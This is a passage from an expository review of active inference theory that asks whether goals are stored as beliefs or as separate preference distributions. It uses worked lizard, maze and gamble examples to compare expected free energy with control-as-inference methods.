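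Wiese hesitates to call the prediction "my arm is moving" a mistake, because the movement makes it true, which suggests that it has a desire's direction of fit. But the state that drives the arm also changes in response to evidence, as a belief does, and Wiese leaves the question open.

One could also defend the precision estimate as a control setting that was never meant to describe the senses. Wiese replies that it does more than switch the senses off, since people still feel the force they exert and the estimate still weights the evidence by degrees. But a volume knob also works by degrees, and its setting doesn't misrepresent how loudly the band played. So the difficulty of telling a goal from a false belief also applies to the weight the brain gives its senses.

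### One state with two jobs

Some evidence suggests that a single state can serve as both estimate and target. In the rubber hand illusion, an experimenter strokes a visible fake hand and the participant's hidden real hand at the same time. Many people come to feel that their real hand is closer to the fake one than it is. Some also push towards the fake hand without knowing it.

*Enacting Proprioceptive Predictions in the Rubber Hand Illusion* (Limanowski, 2022) discusses an active inference model that reproduces this push. The illusion shifts the expected position of the hand, and the motor system starts to move the hand there. A conventional controller set to keep the hand in place would push the other way, to undo a drift that existed only in its estimate. In one experiment, people who felt more drift also pushed harder, though the link was weak. Limanowski notes that the theory could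 equally predict the opposite, because a brain that has already revised its estimate leaves less error for movement to remove.

Yon and colleagues argue that a single state can't represent both that a person's hand is by their side and that they would like it to be holding a mug. Adjusting precision doesn't help, because giving the prediction more weight means giving the evidence less. A prediction with enough weight to move the arm is therefore a poor guide to where the arm is.

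Yet people monitor and correct their reaches as they make them. Active inference can easily explain some of these corrections. If something knocks the arm, reflexes pull it back towards the expected path, even if the brain's estimate of the arm's position is poor. If the cup moves, vision can change the expected path. Corrections that depend on where the arm really is are harder to explain, for example when someone has to judge whether their elbow will clear a glass.

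Yon and colleagues add two clinical examples. People with a drug addiction can feel a strong compulsion to take a drug even when they expect no pleasure from it, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder can feel a strong urge to do something that they believe will have no effect. To describe these cases as predictions, active inference would need one prediction that drives the action and another about its results. For example, the person with the addiction would predict that they will take the drug and also that they won't enjoy it. Separating these two kinds of prediction is close to the distinction that Yon and colleagues want to keep.

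### Separate commands

The brain might alternate between discounting its senses to move the arm and trusting them to check where the arm is. Vance, in *Action Prevents Error*, objects that in active inference the same pathways have to represent both the desired movement and the actual one. While those pathways represent where the arm is, it isn't clear what keeps track of where it was going. Force-matching results also don't suggest that the discounting is brief. In the studies that Valè and colleagues analysed, experimenters measured the force 2 to 2.5 seconds after the signal to start, and people were still pressing too hard.

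Vance also uses the case of people who have lost feedback from their muscles through nerve damage. In active inference, the spinal reflex sends the muscle a signal equal to the difference between the brain's prediction and this feedback. If the prediction is 10 and the feedback is 7, the muscle receives a signal of 3. Without feedback, it receives 10, so the movement should go badly wrong.

Often it does, but not always. One man with this kind of damage could draw figures of eight in the air and drive his old car at night, though he couldn't grasp a pen or learn to drive a new car. Another reached for remembered targets with his eyes closed. He was as accurate as healthy people when he moved fast, but made much larger errors at slow and natural speeds.

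Friston and his colleagues answer that vision can partly replace the lost feedback, but this doesn't explain accurate movements with closed eyes. Patients might also have learned to send different predictions to their muscles, though Vance knows of no evidence for such a period of relearning. Vance also asks why a man who had relearned figures of eight couldn't relearn to hold a pen. Holding a pen depends much more on touch, so the comparison isn't decisive.

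Vance proposes instead that the brain uses motor commands that are separate from its estimate of where the arm is. The brain sends a command to the muscles and uses a copy of it to predict how the movement will feel. If the arm moves as planned, the sensations match the prediction and no error arises. The brain still minimises prediction error, but action prevents the error instead of removing it. Patients do well at fast movements because even healthy people have little time to use feedback during them. The drawback is that the brain again has to work out which commands produce which movements, a problem active inference was meant to avoid.

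### Limiting the attenuation

Defenders can also say that attenuation affects only one sensory channel. If the brain discounts signals from the muscles but still relies on vision, people can see where their hand is while they move it. But if vision feeds into the same estimate that drives the arm, it will pull that estimate back to the hand's real position and weaken the movement. Vision helps only if the brain represents the hand's seen position separately from the prediction that drives the arm, which requires two states.

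Belief and desire might also merge at some levels of the brain's hierarchy but not at others. Yon and colleagues accept this possibility and object only to the claim that the two merge at every level. Limanowski and colleagues describe a model of this kind, in which a simulated arm points at whichever of three targets is highlighted. The top level tracks the highlighted target, the next level selects a sequence of hand positions, and the lowest level turns these into continuous movement.

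Each level has its own kinds of precision, and the modellers changed them separately. When they lowered the precision of plan selection, the arm hovered near the middle and didn't settle on any target. When they weakened the link between the top two levels, the arm was slow to switch to a new target. When they raised sensory precision, the arm moved fairly normally, though its reflexes became exaggerated.

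The result for sensory precision is hard to reconcile with Brown and colleagues' simulations, in which the agent moved less as its senses became more precise. Limanowski and colleagues still describe attenuation as a requirement for starting a movement, and they don't explain the difference. The results may differ because their model chooses the next hand position at a higher level, where evidence that the arm isn't moving can't easily change it. If so, the model avoids the problem by storing the target separately from the estimate of where the arm is.

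Yon and colleagues suggested that planning models could restore the distinction between beliefs and desires, because these models make separate predictions about the state of the world and the actions an agent might take. They added that the theorists who built the models had not used them to do so.

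## Where is the goal stored when the agent plans ahead?

The hand on the ruler and the car in cruise control react to the present and never compare courses of action. *Active inference and epistemic value* (Friston, Rigoli and colleagues, 2015) describes a version of the theory for agents that plan ahead. Such an agent predicts what it would observe under each of several courses of action and gives each one a score, called its expected free energy. The goal enters this score through a separate probability distribution, the prior preference, which most papers label C.

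Planning models usually divide time into steps and the world into a finite list of states. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, describe the standard parts. As an example, take a lizard on a cool morning with its eyes shut. It is either in the sun or in the shade, and it has to work out which from whether its skin feels warm or cold. Its model has four parts:

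- A is the probability of each observation in each state. The lizard feels warm 90 percent of the time in the sun and 20 percent of the time in the shade, where the ground sometimes holds heat.
- B is the probability of each next state, given the present state and an action. If the lizard stays put, its state doesn't change. If it crawls to a nearby rock, it ends up in the sun with a probability of 0.9, wherever it started.
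- C is the prior preference. The lizard's C gives 0.9 to feeling warm and 0.1 to feeling cold.
- D is the probability of each state at the start, here 0.5 for sun and 0.5 for shade.

A plan, or "policy" in the literature, is a sequence of actions. The agent also holds a probability distribution over plans, because in this theory it has to infer its own future actions too. *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error* states that "agents believe they will pursue policies that lead to their goals".

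### One decision

The lizard feels cold. It first uses A and D, but not C, to infer where it is, in the same way that the nurse used her thermometer. Sun gets 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and shade gets 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the probability of shade is 0.4 / 0.45, or 89 percent.

It then uses B and A to predict its chance of feeling warm under each plan. If it stays, it has an 11 percent chance of being in the sun, so its chance of feeling warm is 0.11 × 0.9 + 0.89 × 0.2, or about 0.28. If it crawls to the rock, its chance of feeling warm is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83.

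Next it scores each plan by its expected free energy, which is risk plus ambiguity. A lower score is better. Risk is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted observations and C. Ambiguity is how uncertain the lizard would be about its sensations even if it knew its state, averaged over the states that the plan might lead to. Entropy, or average surprise, measures this uncertainty. It is 0.325 in the sun, where warmth is fairly reliable, and 0.5 in the shade.

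| Plan | Chance of feeling warm | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.278 | 1.101 | 0.481 | 1.582 |
| Crawl to the rock | 0.830 | 0.023 | 0.343 | 0.366 |

Finally, a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The lizard takes the exponential of minus each score, which gives 0.21 for staying and 0.69 for crawling, and divides each by the total. It therefore expects to crawl with a probability of 77 percent. The scores can first be multiplied by a precision parameter, which expresses confidence in plans and is separate from the precision of the senses. Setting it to 4 raises the probability of crawling to 99 percent. Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2022) note in *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* that the agent chooses almost at random when this precision is near zero.

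The lizard acts, feels its skin again and repeats the process. To score a longer plan, the agent adds up the scores of its steps. The number of plans grows quickly with length. Four possible actions over four steps already make 256 plans, so larger models search only the promising ones.

### Two ways to write the score

The formula for expected free energy resembles the one for variational free energy, which is an average over the agent's guess about hidden states. A planning agent doesn't yet have the observation, so it also averages over the observations it predicts. It uses C where it would otherwise use its own forecast of those observations. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, start from this expression for a single future step:

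G = E[ ln Q(s) − ln Q(s | o) − ln C(o) ]

E is the average over the states s and observations o that the agent predicts under the plan. Q(s) is its forecast of the state, and Q(s | o) is what it would believe about the state after observing o. Grouping the terms gives

G = −E[ ln C(o) ] − E[ ln Q(s | o) − ln Q(s) ]

The average of ln C(o) is the plan's extrinsic value, which is high when the agent expects observations it prefers. The other average is the plan's epistemic value, or information gain, which measures how much the agent expects the observation to change its beliefs about the state. A good plan leads to preferred observations, informative ones, or both.

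Bayes' theorem leads from this version to risk and ambiguity. It states that Q(s | o) / Q(s) = P(o | s) / Q(o), where P(o | s) comes from A and Q(o) is the forecast of the observation. Substituting the right-hand side for the left gives

G = E[ ln Q(o) − ln C(o) ] + E[ −ln P(o | s) ]

The first average is risk and the second is ambiguity. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues, 2024) gives the full proof for plans of any length. The lizard's numbers also agree. Crawling has an extrinsic value of −0.479 and an information gain of 0.113, so its score is 0.479 − 0.113 = 0.366. The score for staying is 1.692 − 0.110 = 1.582.

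Information gain hardly matters to the lizard, because both plans would teach it about equally little. It matters more in a simulation from *Active inference and learning* (Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2016). A rat starts at the centre of a T-shaped maze and can make two moves. There is food in the left or the right arm, and a cue in the lower arm shows which. If the rat enters the left or right arm, it can't leave. Friston and colleagues gave finding food a utility of 3, finding nothing in the left or right arm −3, and every other outcome 0. Utility is again the logarithm of the prior preference, so the rat expects food about 20 times (e³) as strongly as a neutral outcome.

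At first the rat has no idea where the food is. Guessing an arm and visiting the cue both have an average utility of zero. But visiting the cue removes all uncertainty about where the food is, which provides ln 2, or 0.69 units of information. Guessing an arm provides slightly less, about 0.60, because even the right arm fails to deliver food 2 percent of the time. So the rat's best first move is to visit the cue. The simulated rat did this for the first 20 trials. The food had stayed on the same side for most of them, and once the rat was confident it would be there, it began to go straight to that side.

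Supporters often present this curiosity as a natural consequence of minimising free energy. Millidge and colleagues argue instead that a different formula extends variational free energy into the future more naturally, and they show that this formula discourages agents from seeking information. Expected free energy equals their formula minus the information gain. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) does not use expected free energy. The two ways of writing expected free energy are equivalent, but that doesn't show that an agent has to use it.

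### Preferring a gamble to a sure thing

Suppose the lizard opens its eyes. It can now always tell whether it is in the sun, so ambiguity is zero and only risk remains. Let C be 0.9 for sun and 0.1 for shade. The lizard can go to a bush that is sunny half the time, a branch that is sunny 90% of the time, or a wall that is always sunny.

The risk of the bush is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or 0.51. The risk of the wall is ln(1/0.9), or 0.105. The branch has zero risk because its probabilities match those in C. With a precision of 1, the softmax gives the branch 40 percent, the wall 36 percent and the bush 24 percent. The lizard therefore slightly prefers the branch, where it might end up in the shade, to the wall, where it is certain to be in the sun, even though it likes sun nine times as much as shade.

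The information gain explains why. The wall has the better extrinsic value, at −0.105 against −0.325 for the branch. But the lizard already knows what it will find at the wall, so it would learn nothing there. At the branch it would find out whether it was in the sun. That information gain is 0.325, which exactly cancels the branch's extrinsic value.

An agent that maximised ln C as its utility would choose the wall, and so would an agent with a setpoint of "sun". C is therefore a target for the agent's whole forecast, rather than an ordinary utility or setpoint. The agent can miss this target by being too sure of a good outcome or by expecting a bad one.

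The formula compares C with the lizard's forecast at each separate step, so a healthy lizard's need to spend about a tenth of its time in the shade doesn't justify this result. Over ten steps, staying at the branch has a total risk of zero if the chance of sun is 0.9 at every step, whatever happened before. Ten steps at the wall have a risk of 1.05. Nine steps at the wall followed by one planned step in the shade have a risk of 9 × 0.105 + ln(1/0.1), or 3.25. This last plan has the worst score, even though its overall share of shade matches C exactly. To get regular shade, a designer would have to add something like body temperature to the model or make C vary over time.

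### Hard preferences and unfamiliar plans

The agent no longer prefers the gamble when C is more extreme. If C gives 0.999 to sun, the wall has a risk of 0.001 and the branch has a risk of 0.37. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) calls a preference hard if nearly all its probability is on one state, and soft if it is spread over several. A hard preference works much like a setpoint, but it can't put all its probability on one state, because any plan that might lead to an outcome with zero probability under C would have infinite risk.

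Hard preferences have their own problem when reaching the goal takes several steps. Suppose C gives 0.92 to the goal tile on a nine-tile grid and 0.01 to each of the others, and the agent knows a route that reaches the goal on the fourth step. At each of the first three steps, the agent is certain to be on a tile other than the goal, which adds ln(1/0.01), or 4.6, to the risk. The last step adds only 0.08, for a total of 13.9. If the agent has never tried a plan and thinks all nine tiles are equally likely at every step, each step adds 1.9, for a total of 7.6. The untried plan has about half the risk of the route that works, because the agent doesn't know where it leads.

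Torresan and colleagues saw this in simulations on such a grid, where plans that would fail sometimes became more probable than plans that would succeed. This can be useful because it makes the agent try unfamiliar plans and learn where they lead. But it also means that a low risk doesn't always indicate that the agent expects to reach its goal.

A designer can avoid the problem by giving the agent a different C for each step, which Torresan and colleagues call goal shaping. If each C gives a probability of 0.92 to the tile the agent should have reached by then, the known route has a total risk of only 0.33. The agent then has a preferred path, somewhat as the Lorenz agent has a preferred pattern of movement. But the designer has to know the route in advance.

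### Preferring a state or an observation

The first lizard preferred to feel warm, but it could instead have preferred to be in the sun. These preferences can lead to different behaviour. Suppose someone puts a heater in the shade and the lizard learns that it feels warm there. A lizard that prefers to feel warm can stay in the shade, while one that prefers to be in the sun still has a reason to move. Powers's claim that control systems control what they sense fits the preference for feeling warm better than the preference for being in the sun.

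A designer also cannot always translate a preference over observations into a preference over states. With its eyes shut, the lizard feels warm 90 percent of the time when it is in the sun, so its preference for feeling warm 90 percent of the time corresponds to always being in the sun. If C gave 0.95 to feeling warm, no mixture of sun and shade could produce that forecast. Champion and colleagues give a similar case with two states and two observations. The better state produces the preferred observation 60 percent of the time, but C gives that observation a probability of 80 percent. Solving for the matching preference over states gives "probabilities" of 2 and −1, which are impossible.

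An agent can still use such a C by choosing whichever plan comes closest. But papers often switch between the two kinds of preference as if they were interchangeable. Champion and colleagues show that when the two are consistent with each other, the score based on states is equal to or higher than the score based on observations. They infer that minimising the first also minimises the second. That doesn't follow in general, because the state-based score is only an upper limit on the observation-based score, and the plan with the lowest upper limit needn't have the lowest score.

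According to Mazzaglia and colleagues, a designer can specify preferences over observations with only a snapshot of the desired outcome. But if the observation is a camera image, the agent has to match something very detailed, and few artificial agents have used this method. Preferences over internal states avoid the need to match such detail, but the designer has to know what the agent's states mean, or use the agent's own model to infer the right state from a snapshot.

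Preferences can also cover combinations. In the task in *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (Champion, Grześ and Bowman, 2022), a square belongs in one place and a heart in another, so the agent needs a preference that depends on shape and position together. Separate preferences for shape and position couldn't express this.

### Reward as something to observe

Many standard test environments for artificial agents supply a numerical reward. In *Scaling active inference*, Tschantz, Baltieri and colleagues (2019) treated this reward as an observation, as if the agent had an extra sense that detected it. They point out that active inference has no built-in way to mark some signals as rewards, because every observation has some prior probability. They therefore gave their agent preferences about the reward signal only. A neural network learned to predict the signal from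 the state of the environment.

They also changed how the agent used its preference. The goal in the test environments is to get as much reward as possible, not a particular amount, so they made extrinsic value rise with the predicted reward. In two tests, balancing a pendulum and controlling a simulated hopper, they also left out information gain, because the rewards alone were enough to guide the agent. The agent performed well in under 100 rounds of training and needed about a tenth as much experience as a standard reinforcement learning method. This is good evidence that planning with a learned model is efficient, but it is little evidence about preferences that work as predictions, because the agent was simply maximising reward.

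Designers of planning agents also use a softmax to turn raw scores into C, as in *Active Inference for Self-Organizing Multi-LLM Systems* (2024). Torresan and colleagues conclude that specifying C amounts to designing a reward function, and that active inference and reinforcement learning have more in common than people often claim. The maze and lizard examples partly support these conclusions, because each number in C can be read as a reward. But an agent that uses the full score also values information, so it may reject the plan with the highest expected reward.

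### No preference at all

If C gives every observation the same probability, every plan has the same extrinsic value, and the plans can differ only in information gain. Leaving the preference out has the same effect. According to *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), an agent whose preferences we ignore "maximises intrinsic value or expected information gain".

A flat C therefore doesn't make the agent indifferent. If the lizard with open eyes has a C of 0.5 for sun and 0.5 for shade, the bush has a risk of zero and the wall 0.69. The lizard goes to the bush because it can't predict what it will find there. Friston and colleagues describe such agents as keeping their options open while avoiding states that give unclear signals, such as a noisy restaurant. Someone who saw the lizard keep returning to the bush might conclude that it likes bushes, although its C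 doesn't favour any outcome.

### Being in the shade and wanting the sun

In the one-step version, the hand at 0 moved because the agent mistakenly estimated its position as 9. The lizard's estimate fits the evidence: it is 89 percent sure that it is in the shade, and it crawls to the rock because C favours warmth. Torresan and colleagues describe risk as the contrast "between how things are and how they should be". Separating the two avoids the problem that Yon and colleagues raised with the hand and the mug, because the agent's estimate of the present can represent where the hand is while C represents where the agent wants it.

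A designer can also change the goal without changing the estimate, as with the thermostat's dial. If we swap the numbers in C so that the lizard prefers to feel cold, it is still 89 percent sure that it is in the shade, but it now expects to stay there with 77 percent probability. If instead B were wrong, and the lizard believed that the rock was usually sunny when it wasn't, it would crawl there and feel cold. That would be evidence against its belief, but no reason to change C.

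Predictions still cause the final movement. In the scheme that Friston and colleagues describe, the agent averages its forecasts over all its plans, giving more weight to the more probable plans, and picks the action whose expected result is closest to that average. The lizard's average forecast is a 70 percent chance of feeling warm at the next step. Crawling would give it an 83 percent chance and staying a 28 percent chance, so it crawls. Its forecast is optimistic, but only about the next moment and only because the lizard expects to act on its preferences.

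C can still affect an agent's beliefs about the present if the agent doesn't know what it has just done. Torresan and colleagues studied agents that have no record of their past actions and have to infer which plan they have been following. These agents judge a plan partly by how well it fits their observations and partly by how good its remaining steps look under C. If such an agent then averages over its plans to estimate where it is, the estimate leans towards places from which it could reach its goal. Clear observations would correct this, and an agent that remembered its own moves would be less prone to the error.

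## Is the preference a separate distribution or a bias in the world model?

The lizard's C looks like a separate part, because a designer can change it without changing A, B or D. But papers on active inference often describe the goal as a bias in the agent's world model. *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that acts to maximise the evidence for a model biased towards its preferences. Sometimes this is just another way to describe C. But some versions of the theory store the goal where a belief would otherwise go, and an agent built that way can come to believe something because it wants it to be true.

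### Three ways to bias a model

Suppose the lizard, with its eyes shut, plans to crawl to the rock. Its ordinary model gives it a 90 percent chance of being in the sun and an 83 percent chance of feeling warm. C gives 0.9 to feeling warm. A designer who wants a single model that predicts warmth with a probability of 0.9 has to change something else too, because the chance of warmth depends on the chance of sun and on how warm each place feels. There are three obvious ways to do it:

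| Model | Chance of sun | Warm if in sun | Warm if in shade | Chance of feeling warm | Chance of sun if it feels cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Biased prior over observations | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Biased prior over states | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Biased likelihood | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

*Whence the Expected Free Energy?* uses a biased prior over observations. Millidge and colleagues set the probability of each sensation to its value in C and keep the ordinary posterior, which is what the agent would infer from each sensation. The lizard therefore draws the same conclusion about its location from feeling cold as it would without the bias, but the model then overestimates how warm both the sun and the shade are.

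Other papers keep the ordinary likelihood and bias the prior over states. Here the lizard can reach 0.9 for warmth only if it is certain to be in the sun, and then no sensation could persuade it otherwise. Biasing the likelihood instead leaves the chance of sun alone and changes how each place feels. (Many pairs of numbers would do this, and the table shows one.)

Millidge and colleagues describe the versions with a biased prior as mathematically equivalent, but these versions can give different scores. Suppose the lizard's preference gives being in the sun a probability of 0.9. The matching preference over sensations gives warmth a probability of 0.83. Crawling to the rock has a risk of zero either way, but staying put has a risk of 1.71 if we compare states and 0.74 if we compare sensations.

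How much harm a bias does depends on what the agent uses the biased model for. A planning agent forecasts with the ordinary A and B and uses the biased model only to score the forecasts, so the lizard never expects the shade to be warmer than it is. But perceiving with a biased model can distort the agent's beliefs about its current state. When the lizard felt cold, it was 89 percent sure that it was in the shade. If a preference of 0.9 for sun had replaced D, the same sensation would have left it 53 percent sure that it was in the sun. The same error occurs in the one-step version, where an agent whose hand was at 0 estimated that the hand was at 9.

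### A separate variable for success

Control as inference, a related method in reinforcement learning, adds the goal to the model without changing the rest of it. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) gives each time step an extra yes-or-no variable for whether it was optimal. The probability of "yes" is proportional to exp(r), where r is the reward at that step. The agent assumes that the answer was "yes" at every step and uses Bayes' theorem to infer which actions would probably have led to that.

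This works well when each action has only one possible result, because the plan with the most reward is then also the most probable plan given success, but it goes wrong when results depend on chance.

Suppose an agent can choose a safe act with a reward of 1, or a gamble that pays 4 with a probability of 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The weight of the safe act is exp(1), or 2.72. The weight of the gamble is

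0.1 × exp(4) + 0.9 × exp(0) = 5.46 + 0.90 = 6.36

If the agent has no prior leaning either way, it gambles with a probability of 6.36 / 9.08, or 70 percent, although the gamble pays only 0.4 on average. (Weights above 1 can't be probabilities. Levine points out that one can subtract the largest reward from all of them, which gives 0.050 and 0.116 here and leaves the ratio unchanged.)

The inference also raises the probability of winning. Winning contributes 5.46 of the gamble's 6.36, so the probability that the agent won, given that it gambled and succeeded, is 0.86. This is correct as an inference about the past. If a neighbour suddenly becomes rich, we might reasonably suspect that they won the lottery, but this is no reason to buy a ticket. The agent's mistake is to choose its action as if its chance of winning were 0.86, when it is really 0.1.

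Levine explains the error as an assumption that the agent can influence chance, subject to a penalty. With a 0.86 chance of winning, the gamble's average reward would be 3.43. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these odds and the real ones, which is 1.58. Subtracting it leaves 1.85, the logarithm of 6.36, compared with 1 for the safe act. Levine calls this influence "a degree of control over the dynamics that is unrealistic" in most problems.

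An agent that reasons this way turns its goal into a false belief, and the belief gets further from the truth as the rewards grow. The real chance of winning is always 0.1, but if we double all the rewards, the agent's estimate rises from 0.86 to 0.997, and it gambles 98 percent of the time. If we halve them, the estimate falls to 0.45 and the two acts are almost tied, at 1.65 for the safe act and 1.64 for the gamble.

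Levine's remedy is to hold the dynamics fixed. The agent may adjust its own choices to fit the assumption of success, but it must keep the real probabilities of what follows from them. It then compares a reward of 1 with an average reward of 0.4, and picks the safe act 65 percent of the time. This is still variational inference, with a restriction on which guesses the agent may consider. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) gives the same diagnosis and remedy. Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2013), in *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference*, also report that applying Bayesian inference directly leads to risk-sensitive control. According to *Risk-Sensitive Variational Actor-Critic* (2025), many methods now impose the restriction, though it can make an agent's choices too random.

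So the restriction, not the success variable alone, protects the agent's beliefs. Levine notes that deleting the variable and multiplying the model directly by exp(r) changes none of the results.

*Whence the Expected Free Energy?* describes active inference in a way that resembles the optimistic version, with an agent that infers which actions it would most probably have taken if its goals had been achieved. But the formula for expected free energy avoids the optimistic version's mistake, because it averages over the agent's ordinary forecast. To apply the formula to the gamble, we can turn the three possible rewards into a C with a softmax. If we leave out a constant shared by both acts, the safe act has a value of 1 and the gamble has a value of 0.73, which is its average reward of 0.4 plus a bonus of 0.33 for its uncertain outcome.

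| Method | Value of the safe act | Value of the gamble | Chance of choosing the safe act | Probability of winning used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control as inference, dynamics free | 1 | 1.85 | 30% | 0.86 |
| Control as inference, dynamics fixed | 1 | 0.40 | 65% | 0.10 |
| Expected free energy | 1 | 0.73 | 57% | 0.10 |

The planning agent prefers the gamble more strongly than the gamble's average reward justifies, but only because it also values information. Its estimate of its chance of winning is unbiased.

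### The lost degree of freedom

In *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) compared the two methods term by term. They concluded that biasing the model removes a degree of freedom, so the designer can set one fewer thing independently.

To show this, they built a version of active inference with a biased likelihood, in which the table that normally gives the probability of each observation in each state holds the value of each state instead. When they filled it with the exponentiated rewards that control as inference uses, the formula became identical to that of a control-as-inference agent that sees its state directly. Their active inference agent was supposed to infer its state from its observations in a partly hidden world. But the formula no longer described what the agent would sense, because value had "hijacked" the observations,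 as they put it.

Suppose a hawk hunts over the sunny patch, which makes the sun half as good for the lizard as the shade. With control as inference, the lizard can have two tables. One gives the chance of feeling warm, 0.9 in the sun and 0.2 in the shade, and the other gives the chance of success, say 0.3 in the sun and 0.6 in the shade. If the lizard starts out thinking both places equally likely and then feels warm, it infers that it is probably in the sun (82 percent) and has reason to leave. If the lizard has room for only one table, and the designer fills it with 0.3 and 0.6, feeling warm becomes evidence for the shade (67 percent), and the lizard may well stay under the hawk.

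The two methods also explore differently. According to Millidge and colleagues, active inference with a biased prior over observations rewards information, while control as inference only encourages some randomness in the agent's actions. They also say that control as inference favours states with reliable observations because it has an ambiguity term that active inference lacks. This last difference depends partly on how they arrange the terms, since expected free energy can also be split into risk and ambiguity.

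The loss is clearest when the goal is in the likelihood. The lizard from the planning model has separate tables for A and C, so it can always infer where it is. But its C covers only warm and cold, so the table can't represent a fear of hawks that the lizard doesn't sense. *Scaling active inference*, by Tschantz and his colleagues, addresses this by adding an extra sense for reward. This restores the missing degree of freedom, but the reward signal does almost the same job as the success variable.

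### Is expected free energy a free energy?

The case for calling C a prior rests partly on how expected free energy is derived. Supporters argue that an agent that always minimises free energy must also expect to choose plans that will minimise it later. Since the agent doesn't know what it will observe, it has to use the expected value of future free energy. If this is right, planning is ordinary inference about the future, and C belongs in the model alongside the other priors.

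In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Millidge and colleagues ask whether this argument calls for expected free energy. Variational free energy compares the agent's belief after an observation with its model, and it is never lower than the surprise. They require any extension to the future to have both properties, and derive one that does, the free energy of the future. It differs from expected free energy in one term. It uses ln Q(s | o), the log of the agent's belief about the state after the observation, where expected free energy uses ln Q(s), the log of its belief beforehand.

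If the lizard crawls to the rock, the average surprise of its sensations under C is 0.479, but its expected free energy is 0.366, because the formula subtracts the information gain. So expected free energy isn't an upper bound on surprise, at least when the agent's inference is accurate. An agent can lower its expected free energy by seeking information, without making its observations less surprising.

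The free energy of the future discourages agents from seeking information when the goal is written as a biased likelihood, as it is in Millidge and colleagues' derivation. If the goal is instead a biased prior over observations, and the posterior is the ordinary one, the posterior terms cancel. The free energy of the future then equals the average surprise, which is 0.479 for the lizard, and it neither rewards nor penalises information.

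This weakens the claim that goals are ordinary priors. An ordinary prior such as D combines with evidence to give a posterior, but C never does this in the planning model. Theorists put C where the agent's forecast of its observations would otherwise be, and that substitution doesn't follow from minimising variational free energy. It may still give a good rule for making decisions, and Millidge and colleagues don't argue against using it, but the claim that C is a belief needs some other support.

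Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025) treat the rule in much this way in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, a review of how active inference relates to other theories of choice. They call it a "modeling postulate" and compare it to the assumption that agents maximise expected utility. They add that the formula is not arbitrary, because one can also derive it from the physics of systems that interact with their surroundings.

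### Two models of the future

Millidge and colleagues propose a replacement, the free energy of the expected future, which explicitly uses two models. The agent forecasts the outcome of a plan with its ordinary model, which they call veridical. It also makes a temporary copy of that model and biases the copy towards what it wants. The plan's score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the forecast and the biased copy, so the agent looks for a plan that brings the two as close together as possible.

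They were partly trying to solve a puzzle about agents that have only a biased model. Such an agent needs accurate predictions to reach its goal, but it isn't clear how it could make them with a model that the goal has distorted.

"Veridical" here means only that desires don't bias the model, which can still be incomplete or wrong. Having both models provides the distinction that the two heat-seeking agents lacked, because a mistake about the local climate would be in the veridical model and a wish for 4 degrees would be in the biased copy.

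If the copy differs only in its prior over observations, the new score equals the lizard's risk, which is 0.023 for crawling and 1.101 for staying. The score omits ambiguity, so the agent has less reason to avoid places where its senses are unreliable. It also turns into variational free energy once the agent has made its observation, so one formula can cover both perception and planning. This result requires the two models to agree about how the present observation arises. Millidge and colleagues assume that they do, because an agent gains nothing by wanting the present to be different.

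Tschantz and colleagues tested the idea on several simulated tasks, including a version of the mountain car. The earlier car climbed because it expected helpful forces that didn't exist. The new agent learned how the car really moves, and its only preference was for a reward signal it received at the goal. It performed optimally from its first trial. An agent with the same preference that didn't seek information usually failed, because it rarely came across the goal. In a cup-catching task, where random movements were enough to find the reward, both agents did about equally well.

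These results are good evidence that seeking information helps when rewards are rare. They also show that an agent can solve the mountain car problem without a false belief about the hill. They don't show how well the method keeps the goal from biasing perception, because the agents could observe the true state of their surroundings.

*Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) extends the comparison to more methods, all of which use a "separate and exogenous" distribution for the agent's desires. An evidence objective makes the agent aim for the outcomes that distribution makes most probable, as an ordinary reward maximiser would. A divergence objective makes the agent match the whole distribution, which also gives it a reason to seek information.

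When one option pays off 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent, people often choose the worse one on about a tenth of their turns. A divergence objective could explain this seemingly irrational habit. It produces exactly this behaviour if the person wants to be paid 82 percent of the time, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. But under the same objective, someone who wants to be paid 90 percent of the time should always choose the better option, so the explanation needs independent evidence about what people want.

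### One distribution for both jobs

By contrast, *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega, Friston and colleagues, 2020) uses a single target distribution both as the model with which the agent interprets its inputs and as a statement of its preferences. The actual distribution describes what really happens, including the agent's guesses about hidden causes. The agent reduces the divergence between the two distributions by changing its guesses through perception and its inputs through action.

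The mathematics merges goal and belief here. A designer can build the target by multiplying a model by a factor for reward, but the two can't be recovered from the product alone. Suppose the lizard's target favours sun over shade by 9 to 1. The lizard might think the two are equally likely and want sun nine times as much, or it might think sun is nine times as likely and not care where it is. Levine describes a similar equivalence for habits. A prior tendency to take one action three times as often as another has the same effect as an extra reward of ln 3, or about 1.1.

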